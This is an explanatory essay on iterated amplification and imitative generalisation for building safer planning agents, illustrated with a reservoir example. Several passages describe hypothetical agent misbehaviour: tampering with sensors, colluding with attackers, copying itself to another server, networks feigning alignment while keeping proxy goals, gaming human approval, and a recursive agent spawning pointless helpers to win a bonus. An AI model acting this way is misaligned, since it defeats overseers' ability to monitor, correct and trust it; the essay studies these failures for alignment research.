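# Learning world models and utility functions by iterated amplification, and planning with them

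## A planning agent and the parts that amplification would replace

A model-based planning agent is an AI system that predicts the consequences of its possible actions and takes the actions whose predicted consequences score best. It has three parts. The world model predicts what will happen, and what the agent will observe, after a sequence of actions. The utility function assigns a value to a predicted course of events. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains systems with rewards, usually call it a reward function. The planner is the search algorithm that uses the other two parts to compare action sequences.

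Engineers normally fit a world model directly to recorded data and a reward function to quick human ratings. In March 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, proposed building both from very large numbers of small human judgements, which people would make with the help of AI models. He calls this procedure iterated amplification. He thought it had a chance of producing an agent that would be nearly as capable as an ordinary one and would do nothing terrible.

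Suppose an agent of this kind operates a reservoir above a town. Its actions are the settings of the gates, and its observations are the readings of a gauge in the river and the pictures from a camera on the dam. If a stands for a sequence of actions and o for a sequence of observations, the world model supplies a probability M(o | a) and the utility function a number U(a, o). The planner looks for the actions with the highest expected value:

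value(a) = Σ_o M(o | a) · U(a, o)

The sum runs over every sequence of observations that might follow. (If later actions can depend on earlier observations, the planner searches over branching plans.) With three gate settings and one decision an hour, a single day has 3^24 possible action sequences, about 282 billion, so the planner must evaluate only a small, well-chosen fraction of them.

### The 2018 baseline

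Christiano first described a specific agent that he considered unsafe, as a benchmark for his own proposals. He wanted this comparison because developers under competitive pressure will be tempted to build an unsafe system if it performs much better than a safe one.

The baseline trains three things in parallel. One is a generative model, which serves as the world model. It predicts each observation from the actions and observations before it, and training adjusts it to maximise the log probability of what the agent actually saw:

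Σ_t log M(o_t | o_1 … o_{t−1}, a_1 … a_{t−1})

Christiano remarked that this is a poor way to train such a model, though he thought the flaw made little difference to his argument.

The system also learns a reward function. People score sequences of actions, each shown with the observations that the generative model predicts for it. Supervised learning on these scored examples then trains a network to predict the scores. People see the sequences that currently rank highest in the search, so they score the plans that the agent is closest to carrying out.

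The remaining component is a pair of learned networks that guide the search. The policy suggests the next action, and the value function estimates the future return. The baseline trains them roughly as DeepMind trained AlphaZero, its program for Go, chess and shogi. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds a tree of possible action sequences and explores the promising branches more. Guided by the networks, the search usually finds a better move than the policy would suggest alone. Training then adjusts the policy to predict the move that the search found, and the value function to predict the value that the search arrived at. Better networks improve the next search, which then provides better training targets. Because the baseline lacks the exact rules and unambiguous final result that AlphaZero had, it samples the consequences of actions from the generative model and takes its scores from the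 reward function.

With very powerful networks, Christiano thought, such a system could plausibly outcompete humans decisively.

### How the baseline fails

The reward function measures how good a sequence looks to people. While the agent's plans are simple, a person can follow the actions and object to a suspicious one. Christiano expects this check to weaken as the agent improves, because people will no longer understand the reasons for many individual actions and will have only the predicted observations to go by, which give a narrow view of the world. The reservoir agent can keep the gauge reading low by keeping the river low or by getting someone to move the gauge, and both plans earn the same score. Tampering will often be easier, because the gauge's signal can be almost anything, while hydrology limits what the river can do. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) later described the same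 worry in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, using an example in which some action sequences would make cameras show happy people regardless of what was really going on.

Christiano's examples suggest that even a vigilant overseer could miss the tampering. An agent could cooperate with an outside attacker who quietly corrupts the sensor, or place a copy of itself on another server and have the copy do the work. Christiano thinks people would struggle to detect such schemes even in an agent of human ability. The planner also searches for whatever action sequences score highly, so it would use its full search power to find tampering that escapes notice.

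Giving better instructions to the people who score plans does not obviously help. They could score a plan by whether it leaves humans in control, so that mistakes can be corrected later. But it is very hard to tell whether people really are in control, with accurate information and their orders faithfully carried out, or only feel that way. If the agent gains by having real control, and the score measures only whether people appear to have it, the search will find plans that exploit the difference. The scorers could look ahead to when people try to use their control and check whether they get what they want, but this requires judging whether the outcome is what they want. Scoring the outcome directly is the other strategy, and it requires people to evaluate the whole world, far in the future, under conditions nobody has experienced. Christiano called both strategies unworkable, based on arguments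 and a strong suspicion rather than an experiment.

Where a planning agent's reward should come from is still an open question. A 2025 essay, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, criticises a proposal to draw rewards from signals that an agent encounters while acting freely in its environment. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* calls reward design the central unsolved problem for model-based agents that learn continually, and says that recent progress in AI has not solved it.

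Another problem can arise even if people's scores are sound. The reward function is a learned network, and it may be accurate on the sequences that people scored but give very high values to some bad outcomes that never came up. Small, deliberately chosen changes to an image can make a classifier label it absurdly. These adversarial examples suggest how strangely networks can behave on inputs far from their training data. Random errors like these might be tolerable if the agent ran into them only by chance, but the planner searches for high scores. To produce a really bizarre input, it needs a good deal of control over its own observations, and so over its surroundings. It would therefore reach most of these errors by acquiring influence.

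Collecting human scores for the problematic observations and adding them to the training data might fix this. Christiano thought the danger was serious only if the errors were hard to remove, in which case repeated patching could eventually lead to an agent that can control its observations only by overpowering people. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that even a reward that rarely differs from what the designers want can lead an agent into very bad states, in theory and in practice. A common countermeasure is to penalise the agent for departing from a trusted policy. They show that this penalty becomes unreliable for an advanced agent when the policy is only a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted agent would do.

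The policy and value function can also go wrong. Training selects them for good results on the cases met so far, and Christiano expects that a very large number of networks would achieve those results while encoding the wrong goal. Suppose the reservoir agent's networks favour plans that keep the gauge needle in its green band. During training, these plans also keep the town dry. Then a flood shifts the gauge, so a needle in the green band no longer means that the town is safe, and the agent uses a powerful search to find plans that keep the needle there anyway. This is an example of distributional shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it meets in use.

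More training may not fix this problem. In Christiano's account, the networks start out empty and gradually pick up messy heuristics that go along with good performance. These heuristics are probably simpler than what people want. As the reward function comes to require closer agreement with human wishes, the networks can improve either by adopting those wishes as their goal or by keeping their heuristic goals and getting better at working out what people will reward, because pleasing people serves those goals for now. Both kinds of network earn the same reward. He expected some of each, and he cited human evolution as a precedent, since selection for reproductive fitness produced creatures with many other goals. Many deployed systems might share the defect and fail at the same time.

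*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) turned this concern into a field of study. It uses the term mesa-optimisation for cases where a trained model is itself an optimiser, and examines when this happens and how the model's objective will differ from its training objective. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) separates two questions that the baseline does not distinguish. Outer alignment concerns whether people would like a model that pursued the training objective, and inner alignment concerns whether training produces such a model. Amplification mainly addresses outer failures, such as scores that reward good appearances, rather than inner ones, such as the needle-watching networks.

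### Amplification, distillation and HCH

Some tasks are too large for a person to demonstrate or even to judge. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the examples of setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. One could judge an economic policy by waiting several years to see how the economy grew, but a system learns very slowly from such feedback. They propose amplification, in which a human expert answers a hard question by delegating subquestions to several copies of the model being trained and combining the answers. They write Amplify^H(X) for a human H working with copies of a model X.

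Take the question "Can we open the lower gate for six hours tonight without flooding the town?" The person in charge might not know. They can ask three copies of the model easier things:

- How much does each hour of opening raise the river in town? (10 cm.)
- How far is the river below its banks now? (80 cm.)
- How much will tonight's rain add? (10 cm.)

Six hours of opening add 60 cm and the rain adds 10 cm, so the river rises 70 cm and stays 10 cm below its banks. The person answers yes if that margin seems enough with a town at stake, which is a value judgement. Christiano and colleagues stress that the standard for a good answer is implicit in how the person puts the pieces together, and that nothing outside the process defines it.

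Distillation means training a fast model to reproduce what the slower amplified system would answer. The new model sees the question about the gate and learns to give the final answer at once, without the subquestions. It can then serve as the helper in the next round, where it can handle harder subquestions than its predecessor could. Iterated amplification alternates the two steps:

A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

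A[n] is the model after n rounds. A[0] answers at random, so its help is useless and Amplify(H, A[0]) is about as good as the person alone. If distillation were perfect, A[1] would answer like a person working alone, A[2] like a person with helpers who each work alone, and A[3] like a person whose helpers each have helpers of their own.

With ten subquestions per person, A[11] would match a tree of people that goes ten levels below the person at the top. That tree contains (10^11 − 1)/9 people, about 11 billion, which is more than are alive. Each training question would still require only one person and ten calls to a model. Distillation makes this possible, but it can also introduce mistakes, which may compound because each round learns from the answers of the previous one.

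The formula simplifies the actual procedure, in which all the processes run at once instead of in separate rounds. One process records how H breaks up questions and combines the answers, and another trains a stand-in, H′, to predict those decisions. H′ then works with copies of X to produce many questions and answers, and X learns from them while the other processes continue. As X improves, these answers stay modestly better than those it could give alone. Christiano and colleagues expect H′ to need much less human data than learning whole tasks would, because it has to learn only how to split questions and combine answers.

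Amplification closely resembles AlphaZero, as the paper points out. In AlphaZero, a search improves on the network's moves, and the network then learns to produce the better moves directly. In amplification, a person with helpers replaces the search. But AlphaZero has an external measure of success (who won the game), while amplification has only the person's way of dividing and recombining questions.

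If the loop ran forever and distillation lost nothing, the model would reach a fixed point A*, where A* = Amplify(H, A*). Christiano calls this system HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". It is an idealised, infinitely deep tree in which each person answers a question with the help of other people who can do the same. Nobody could run it, and Hubinger notes that reaching it by training would take a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, and hence infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. HCH is still a useful target to reason about, because one can ask whether it would give good answers and, separately, how far a real trained model falls short of it.

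The trained model does not retain the decomposition tree and may use its own methods to solve the problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues consider this an advantage, because solving pieces independently can be very inefficient. It also means that the careful human reasoning behind the answers does not guarantee anything about what happens inside the network that imitates them.

### The three replacements

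Christiano's safer design has the same three parts as the baseline (a model, a reward function and a guided search) but produces each one differently.

Amplification first replaces the way the world model is made. The baseline's generative model learns to predict sensor readings, and anything else it represents about the river remains implicit in its weights. In the replacement, an overseer (the person, alone or amplified, whose judgements supply the training signal) answers questions about what would follow from an action, and distillation turns the answers into a fast predictor. This model can make predictions about water levels, gauges and people. However, a person's unaided beliefs about rivers are worse than what a network can learn from years of measurements. Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, addressed this by having people judge how plausible a background description of the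 world is, and what it implies about one case at a time, while an optimiser searches for the description that best accounts for the data. He wanted this for safety as well as accuracy. A network fitted directly to data generalises in whatever way the training method favours, and he saw no reason to expect the results to resemble the beliefs of a thoughtful person who had studied the same data.

Amplification also produces the reward function, which works on the same representation as the world model. If the model tracks the water level separately from the gauge's display, the reward function can value the level itself, which it could not do if it saw only the display. An amplified overseer judging a plan can also ask subquestions that a hurried rater would never get to, such as whether the plan involves someone tampering with the gauge. People must also be able to understand the shared representation.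 If the world model simulated every particle in the valley, it would include the townspeople, but nobody would know how to find them or tell whether they were well.

There is a short argument that a well-informed overseer would be enough to get the incentives right. Let the agent's reward for an action a be E[U(a)], the true utility that the overseer expects from it, and assume that the agent always takes the action with the higher reward. If the agent prefers a1 to a2, then the overseer expects more utility from a1. Suppose the overseer also knows everything the agent knows. Then anyone who trusts the overseer's beliefs over the agent's and over their own must agree that a1 is the better choice. The argument depends on the overseer being this well informed, a property that Christiano calls universality. In *Towards formalizing universality* he describes it as being better informed than any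 particular simpler computation, and says that the alignment of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH has it. The argument also assumes that there is no distributional shift.

The remaining change deals with that omission by training the policy and value function to avoid bad behaviour in the worst case, as well as to perform well on average. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on *Learning the prior*, gave an example of why good average performance is not enough. A model trains on N questions and then answers 10N more from the same pool, giving a catastrophic answer with probability 1/(10N) each time. The chance that no such answer turns up in training is (1 − 1/(10N))^N, or about 90 per cent. The chance of at least one in use is about 63 per cent. The two sets of questions have exactly the same distribution, so even perfect sampling gives no protection. Christiano agreed that his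 method bounds only average quality and that something else must deal with failures too rare to appear in training. His candidates are verification, tools for inspecting what a network computes, and adversarial training, in which a second system searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and adds them to the training data.

Training a system not to misbehave requires a definition of misbehaviour, which Christiano did not have in 2018. His leading candidate was incorrigible behaviour. A corrigible system leaves people informed and able to correct or stop it. The same worst-case methods would have to cover the distilled world model and reward function, because they are neural networks too. Christiano told a reader that an image classifier trained by the method of *Learning the prior* would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, for the same reason that existing classifiers are.

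### One world model or a distribution over several

In the gate example, the third helper said that the rain would add 10 cm. Suppose the true figure depends on how much of the rain on the hills reaches the river, which nobody has measured. One hypothesis, with a probability of 70 per cent, is that the rain adds 10 cm. The other, with a probability of 30 per cent, is that it adds 30 cm, so that the river rises 90 cm and spills over. Opening the gate is worth 1 if the town stays dry and −10 if it floods, and leaving it shut is worth 0. A planner that uses only the best single model opens the gate, but one that weighs both hypotheses keeps it shut, because the expected value of opening it is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−10) = −2.3.

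A single model can also be probabilistic, as the baseline's generative model is, and could assign a 30 per cent chance to flooding. The two approaches then agree about one night, but they may differ greatly over ten similar nights. If the single model treats the nights as independent, it gives a chance of 0.7^10, about 3 per cent, that the town stays dry throughout. Under the two hypotheses the chance is 70 per cent, because the hills are the same every night. A planner with both hypotheses can also open the gate briefly and watch the river to find out which is right. A good enough sequence predictor could imitate all of this by adjusting its forecasts as evidence comes in, but it lacks an explicit list of hypotheses that an overseer could read and question, and that a planner could consult to see where their predictions differ.

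The 2018 text has one generative model and one reward function. In posts on universality from 2019, Christiano considered using iterated amplification or HCH to learn a distribution over models and a separate distribution over utility functions, and then planning with an off-the-shelf algorithm such as MCTS. *Learning the prior* (July 2020) concerns only prediction and supplies no distribution over utility functions. Its background description, Z, can itself express uncertainty. Christiano's example is a statement that R0, the number of people whom one infected person goes on to infect, is uniform between 2 and 3. He told a reader that Z is like a distribution over programs, described in a way that humans can comprehend. A planner that combines the method for fitting Z with the two distributions of 2019 and the guided search of 2018 is a synthesis of proposals that Christiano made at different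 times.

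## How well problems can be solved in small pieces

In Christiano's design, the world model and the utility function both come from answers that no single person could work out. The design works only if many people, each judging a small part of a problem, can together reach a very good answer.

Each step of the training loop requires less than this. In Christiano and colleagues' scheme, a person coordinating several copies of a model only has to do slightly better than one copy alone. If ten copies together are 10 per cent better than one, the model can learn from them, and the next round starts from a higher level. The copies can work one after another, so a problem doesn't have to split into parallel parts. Unlike a company's staff, they also have no careers or politics to manage. But every round has to bring further gains, even on questions as hard as what a plan would do to a town and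 whether that would be good for the people in it.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five algorithmic tasks. In each, a neural network received a set of facts, such as the connections in a graph, and answered questions about them. A hand-written program took the person's place. It could split a question, look up single facts and combine answers, but the network had to answer the sub-questions.

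| Task | Question | How the program split it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after up to 63 repetitions of a shuffle? | Ask about half the repetitions, twice | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined in terms of other variables? | Look up the definition, ask for the two variables in it, combine them | 6,000 |
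| Wildcard search | What is the sum of a function over all bit strings that match a pattern? | Put 0 in the first blank, then 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is one point of a graph from another? | Ask for the first point on the way, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree that contains this point? | Ask for a point nearer the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |

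Suppose the question is where an item goes after 13 repetitions of a shuffle. The program queries the network for the item's position after 6 repetitions, then for where an item in that position goes after 6 more, and looks up the last move directly. The network first learns to handle two or three repetitions, which the program can work out by lookups alone. The program can then use the network to work out four to seven, and so on up to 63.

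For comparison, Christiano and colleagues also trained networks on the correct answers. Amplification learned all five tasks without those answers, with at worst a modest slowdown, and used about twice as much computation per question. Training on the correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while amplification needed only the thousands of calls in the table, because the stand-in, H′, soon learned how the program splits questions.

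In the experiments, a network learned from answers it had helped to produce, without outside correction. One worry was that it would drift into nonsense, but on these tasks it did not. The paper acknowledges that the results shed no light on the larger assumption that people can decompose interesting real problems. Each puzzle had a known, exact decomposition, every lookup returned a true fact, and the researchers chose training questions that covered all the subquestions. In OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), Christiano and Amodei explained that they had not yet used a human because this would have introduced complications.

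### How errors accumulate

Outside such puzzles, some sub-answers will be wrong. If a result depends on 1,000 steps and each is right 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance that all of them are right is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. With 10,000 steps, it falls to about 1 in 22,000. To have a 90 per cent chance of getting all 1,000 steps right, a system can make only about one error per 9,500 steps.

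These figures assume that errors are independent and that any one of them ruins the result. In many human judgements, some errors do not affect the result. In the gate example, the decision would not change if a helper put the night's rain at 12 cm instead of 10, but it would if a helper misread the height of the banks by a metre.

Voting can reduce the error rate. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, put the same small question to a language model again and again until one answer leads every other by k votes. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one wrong answer to compete with, the right answer wins with probability

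1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

For p = 0.999 and a lead of two votes, the error rate per step drops from one in a thousand to about one in a million. The chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 37 per cent to 99.9 per cent, with a little over twice the computation. The required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

Voting works best on very small pieces. A model that is 99 per cent reliable on each step will get 500 steps in one attempt all right less than 1 per cent of the time, so there are seldom two correct attempts to agree. By the paper's formulas, doing a million-step task in blocks of 500 would cost more than a hundred times as much as doing it one step at a time, for the same 90 per cent chance of success.

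Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In earlier tests, single language models usually managed five or six disks and then failed almost completely. Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, for which the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Each call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, received a general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned one move and the new position. The system accepted a move only once it led by three votes, and it made every move correctly.

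Voting relies on errors being different each time. If a model's 0.1 per cent error rate comes entirely from one step in a thousand that every copy gets wrong in the same way, voting confirms the mistake, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps stays at 37 per cent. Meyerson and colleagues saw some evidence of this problem. One move took 18 rounds of voting, and the first two votes were both wrong more often than independent errors would explain. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (word fragments) were wrong roughly 10 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for shorter ones. Discarding long or badly formatted answers removed some of the shared errors. Voting also does harm when a model is usually wrong. If each answer has a 40 per cent chance of being right, requiring a lead of three votes lowers that chance to 23 per cent.

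Amplification is especially vulnerable to shared errors because all the helpers are copies of one model that learned from the same few people. If those people are too relaxed about a 10 cm margin below the river bank, the copies will be too, and a vote among a thousand of them won't correct the error.

An independent check can catch errors that a vote would miss. If a checker detected nine in ten errors and had those steps redone, the chance of completing all 1,000 steps would rise to about 90 per cent, provided that the checker did not share the model's blind spots. Designs differ in how much checking they include. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), a model that delegates a task must write down weighted criteria for success before its helper starts, so that it cannot adjust them to fit the result. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) includes instructions under which each helper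 sees only its own subproblem and must use earlier results without recomputing them, so an early mistake carries through every later step.

The Hanoi result concerns carrying out a plan, since the researchers supplied the strategy and fixed the size of a step in advance. They say that finding a good decomposition is a separate problem. They also tried having some agents propose ways to split a task and others vote on the proposals, and they call the early results on multiplying long numbers promising.

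### Models that choose their own subproblems

In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained language models to split tasks themselves. Their agent writes short programs that can start new copies of the agent on subtasks, and those copies can start further copies. Reinforcement learning rewards each copy for succeeding at its own task and, in some runs, adds a bonus based on the share of the copies it started that succeed. The researchers compared these agents with single agents they trained on the same tasks.

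The clearest test was an invented crafting game in which making one item may require making several others first. Both kinds of agent trained only on problems four to six levels deep. On problems seven to nine levels deep, the recursive agent succeeded 88 per cent of the time and the single agent 20 per cent, even though the whole task fit in the single agent's context window (the text a model can take in at once). When the researchers cut the window to 8,000 tokens, the recursive agent still solved 88 per cent of these deeper problems, while the single agent solved none.

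The advantage was smaller on less tidy material. On questions about very long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, the average score rose from 0.20 to 0.32, and on research questions that require a chain of web searches, the success rate rose from 24 to 40 per cent. That last test had only 50 questions, so the difference is eight questions. *Recursive Agent Optimization* also reports that recursive agents finished the hard crafting problems in less than half the time, because their helpers could work in parallel. But they took about 18 times as long on the web questions, because each search depended on the one before.

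Other work on recursive models reports similar gains. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a recursive version of GPT-5-mini outperformed the larger GPT-5 on difficult tests with long inputs, and cost less per question. It attributes this to models becoming less accurate as their input grows, since splitting keeps each input short. This is good news for amplification, but it shows only that splitting makes up for a weakness in reading long texts, not that it can replace sustained thought.

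Delegation can also fail in ways that a tree of sensible people would avoid. An agent may hand its entire task to a helper, which hands it to another, without anyone doing the work. *LCM* (2026) prevents this by requiring every nested delegation to pass on strictly less than the agent's own task. Gandhi and colleagues found a different failure when they based the bonus on the number of successful helpers instead of the share that succeeded. The agent learned to launch many helpers on easy, pointless subtasks, and its success on the real task collapsed after about 40 training steps.

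These agents differ from Christiano's proposal in where their rewards come from. They learn from tasks with checkable answers, or from another language model that judges the subtasks, whereas amplification is meant for questions without checkable answers. They also keep running the tree when in use, while distillation is supposed to make it unnecessary. Christiano wants the overhead of alignment, as a share of the total, to shrink towards zero as AI systems grow. He told a reader that even a fixed overhead equal to the resources the unsafe system uses would make him pessimistic.

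### What may not come apart

In spring 2018 Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. His announcement, *Prize for probable problems*, listed some obstacles he thought might be fatal. One was that important parts of human thought might be too large to learn safely from a person and yet impossible to split safely into smaller pieces.

The computer engineer Wei Dai worried that tasks such as translation and creative insight may be hard to break into small pieces. Translators rely on a feel for two languages that takes years to develop, and they can explain few of their choices. Creative solutions can also come to mind suddenly after hours or years of work. Wei Dai suspected that during this time the brain builds ways to think about the problem and uses them to guide a search. People cannot observe these processes in themselves, so they do not know which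 subquestions to delegate. In the reservoir example, splitting up the problem might lose the judgement of an engineer who has watched the river for thirty years and can tell when a bank is about to give way but cannot explain how.

Christiano answered the two cases differently. He thought expert translators were a useful but possibly harmful source of data. A system could copy their skill without breaking it into pieces, but its designers would then have to think about human psychology and what else the system was copying. He considered this problem outside his project, which was to find safe counterparts to particular training methods. Wei Dai objected that a competitor would not restrict itself in this way. He thought amplification could be aligned if it used small enough pieces, or could match the best systems if it used large ones, but could not do both.

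Christiano argued that if reinforcement learning can teach a network to have creative insights, amplification can too, because the amplified system can run a search and the network can learn to predict the results. He thought the difficulty was searching without introducing harmful optimisation. If he is right, amplification doesn't need to reproduce how an inventor thinks, but its safety depends on whoever judges the search results.

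Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a broader objection in a critique published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He could not see a concrete way to make all the parts of the scheme work at once, and he thought Christiano's answers to one difficulty tended to make others worse.

They have repeatedly disagreed about what a thinker carries from one day to the next. A scientist might need a week to absorb everything known about a problem, then disappear, leaving notes that take a successor a week to read. If each successor also disappeared after a week, the chain might never make progress, however long it was. Yudkowsky gave calculus as an example of understanding that is hard to build up this way.

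Christiano replied that calculus is a poor example because people have formalised it. Short-lived workers can pass formal statements to one another. Intuition's role is to quickly reach conclusions that would take a long time to derive step by step, and a distilled network can supply that speed. It doesn't matter if the hypothetical tree is hugely wasteful, because training never builds more than a small part of it at once. But he accepted that nobody knew whether a large number of helpers could together keep track of the state of a difficult investigation. Another drawback he noted is that people who manipulate symbols by formal rules may be unable to tell whether a theory only makes predictions or is itself an optimiser with aims of its own.

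The Hanoi experiment does little to settle this, because the puzzle's state is just the position of 20 disks. Each new worker can read it quickly and doesn't need to know the earlier moves, even after half a million of them. The web research questions are a somewhat better test because each search depends on earlier findings, and the recursive agent failed on them 60 per cent of the time.

Computer science has a similar difficulty, in that some computations probably cannot run if everything known so far must pass through a narrow channel every few steps. Enough people could get around this by each imitating a single logic gate, since a large enough circuit can compute anything. But none of them would know what the circuit was computing, so their good intentions would not affect its output.

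### Whether a tree of well-meaning people is safe

HCH can therefore fail even if every person in it is sensible and kind. One precaution is to limit how much each person sees. Otherwise a single input, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a threat of blackmail, might corrupt someone near the top, who could then corrupt the helpers.

Eric Langlois won $3,000 of Christiano's prize for arguing that this protects the individual people better than the system as a whole. People who pass small messages can together carry out any computation, so a hostile input could in effect be a program that the tree runs without anyone recognising it. Attackers already do something similar to ordinary software by stringing together fragments of code that are harmless in their original places. William Saunders, another prizewinner, added that such an attack is harder to notice when each person sees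 only a small part of the problem.

Hubinger is less worried about alignment. He argued that HCH consists of people, who can be instructed not to run arbitrary programs, and he thinks that a tree with careful instructions is more likely to be too weak than to be misaligned. But human society also consists of people, and it often does things that no intelligent person would have chosen. The instructions that keep HCH safe may also limit what it can do. Anyone can make HCH safe by telling its members to answer only simple arithmetic questions, so a claim that HCH is aligned is informative only if it specifies how capable HCH is.

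Langlois pointed to a more ordinary cause of failure. Someone facing a hard decision will naturally ask, for many possible actions, what would happen and how good that would be. This is a search, and it can find the outcomes that people misjudge, even if there are only a few. Christiano identified the same flaw in the reward function of his unsafe baseline. Some defenders of decomposition have since stopped relying on HCH being good, and instead ask whether a team of weaker agents can compete with a stronger one.

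### Imitation or approval

There are two ways to train a model on an amplified overseer's judgements. In imitation, the model learns to give the answer that the overseer would have given. In approval-based training, it gives an answer of its own, the overseer scores it, and the model learns to score well. If X is the model and Q a question, the two objectives are:

- imitation: minimise the difference between X(Q) and Amplify^H(X)(Q)
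- approval: maximise the score that Amplify^H(X) gives to X(Q)

The 2018 experiments trained the model by imitation, but Christiano and colleagues already suspected that many important applications would learn a reward function from the amplified system and train the model to maximise it. Christiano and Ought, a research organisation with a project on this kind of decomposition, later moved towards training models on approval.

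The main reason for training the model to seek approval rather than to imitate was that an amplified overseer can become more capable than the model can imitate. Suppose the overseer forecasts a flood with a forty-stage calculation and the model can manage only twenty stages. A model that imitates may copy the first stages, go wrong and produce a useless figure, whereas one that seeks approval has reason to give a rough estimate it can manage. Scores may also carry more information than a measure of similarity, since people can often judge an answer they could not have produced, and reinforcement learning may get better results.

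*"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* describes approval and iterated amplification as separate foundations of Christiano's programme. The idea behind approval is that an agent that does only what its supervisors would want will not lie to them, because they would not want to be lied to.

Hubinger defended imitation as safer than approval-based training. Perfect imitation would produce HCH, a tree of people, which one can at least reason about. Perfect approval-based training would produce a tree in which people alternate with models optimizing for high scores, and he considers human approval easy to game. A strong enough learner would find any exploitable flaw in the scoring process. People could write their own answer first and then score the model's by how close it comes, but he doubts that this is enough, because they would still read the model's answer and it might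 change their minds.

Saunders thinks the difference is smaller than it looks. The people in an imitated tree will meet problems they cannot solve by splitting, and they will search for the answer that seems best to them, which means choosing by approval again. He would use imitation wherever a decomposition works without such a search and approval only for the rest, with automatic checks to reject answers outside a class known to be safe.

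In the reservoir example, the choice between imitation and approval affects what kind of mistake to expect from a model that can't do the flood calculation. A model trained to imitate will probably make a mistake that an engineer could spot. One trained to win approval may instead produce a wrong forecast that convinces the engineer the town will stay dry.

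## Learning world models under a human prior

The reservoir agent's world model has to answer questions that people cannot settle by discussion, however well they divide the work. For example, how far the river rises after a day of heavy rain depends on the soil and the slopes, and people learn this by measuring. Suppose the operators have a dataset D of forty years of hourly records, about 350,000 in all, each with the rain, the gate settings and the river level that followed. The agent needs answers to a different set of questions, D*, about storms heavier than any on record and gate settings that nobody has tried.

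The usual method fits a network to D and then applies it to D*. Many networks fit D about equally well, and the training method determines which one results. It might favour the network with the smallest weights, the one that is easiest to find, or the one that best tolerates random deletions of its parts. Christiano calls such a preference an implicit prior. Suppose the operators opened the lower gate only in dry weather. The river is then low whenever the gate is open in D, and a network could fit the records by treating the open gate as a cause of low water. It would predict that opening the gate in a heavy storm protects the town, and the planner would open it. Anyone who knows that the gate lets water out towards the town would reject this explanation, however well it fits the records.

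If D is small, the operators could hire a hydrologist to read all of it and forecast the answer to every question in D*. If D* has too many questions for her, she can forecast the answers to a random sample, and a network can learn to predict her forecasts for the rest. She generalizes from old storms to new ones, so the network only has to generalize from her sampled forecasts to others of the same kind.

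However, nobody can read 350,000 records and remember what they learned from them. *Learning the prior* addresses this case. Its background description, Z (also called the background model), might contain a few forecasting formulas, some assumptions about the valley and estimates of many quantities.

### The procedure

Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, calls it imitative generalisation. Her post *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (2021) gives a simplified version without amplification:

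1. People read candidate Zs and judge how plausible each one is before they see how well it fits the data. A network, the prior model, learns to predict these judgements.
2. People take a question x from D, assume that everything in Z is true, and judge how probable each answer y would be. A second network, the likelihood model, learns to predict those judgements.
3. An optimiser searches for the Z with the highest total score, using the two networks in place of the people.
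4. As the search moves to new candidates, people judge those too, and both networks train on the new judgements.
5. People receive the winning Z, written z*, and use it to answer a random sample of the questions in D*. A third network learns from their answers and handles the remaining questions.

In symbols, with P_H for the probabilities that people assign, the search in the third step looks for

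z* = argmax over z of [ log P_H(z) + Σ_(x,y) in D log P_H(y | x, z) ]

The first two networks save human labour. Scoring 1,000 candidates on 350,000 records by hand would take 350 million judgements, and a serious search would involve far more candidates. People also find it hard to assign a probability to a long document, so Barnes would have them compare two Zs, or two answers, and recover the scores from the comparisons.

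The likelihood model trains only to match what people would predict from Z, never on the true answers in D. Christiano pointed this out when Charlie Steiner raised the concern that facts about the river could end up in the model instead of in Z. Suppose melting snow raises the river every April and Z doesn't include this. People who rely on Z will get April wrong, and the likelihood model should reproduce their mistake. The search can improve the score only by adding something about snow to Z, where people can read it.

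A simpler scheme would train a network to make forecasts and explain each one, penalising it when an explanation sounds suspicious. But the explanation need not reflect the computation that produced the forecast. In imitative generalisation, people use the explanation to make the forecasts, so an explanation that omits the important part leads to bad forecasts.

Z also lets the overseer answer questions without going back to the data each time. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Barnes described two AI debaters who disagree about a physics problem. One claims that conservation of energy usually gives the right answer to such problems, while the other prefers to work out the forces. Neither has any argument except experience with many examples. A judge could settle the matter by going through all the examples, but would have to do so again whenever a similar claim came up. With Z,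 the system goes through the data once and the judge looks up the result. An amplified overseer that lacks such an object has to search the data every time, decline to answer, or trust an unchecked answer.

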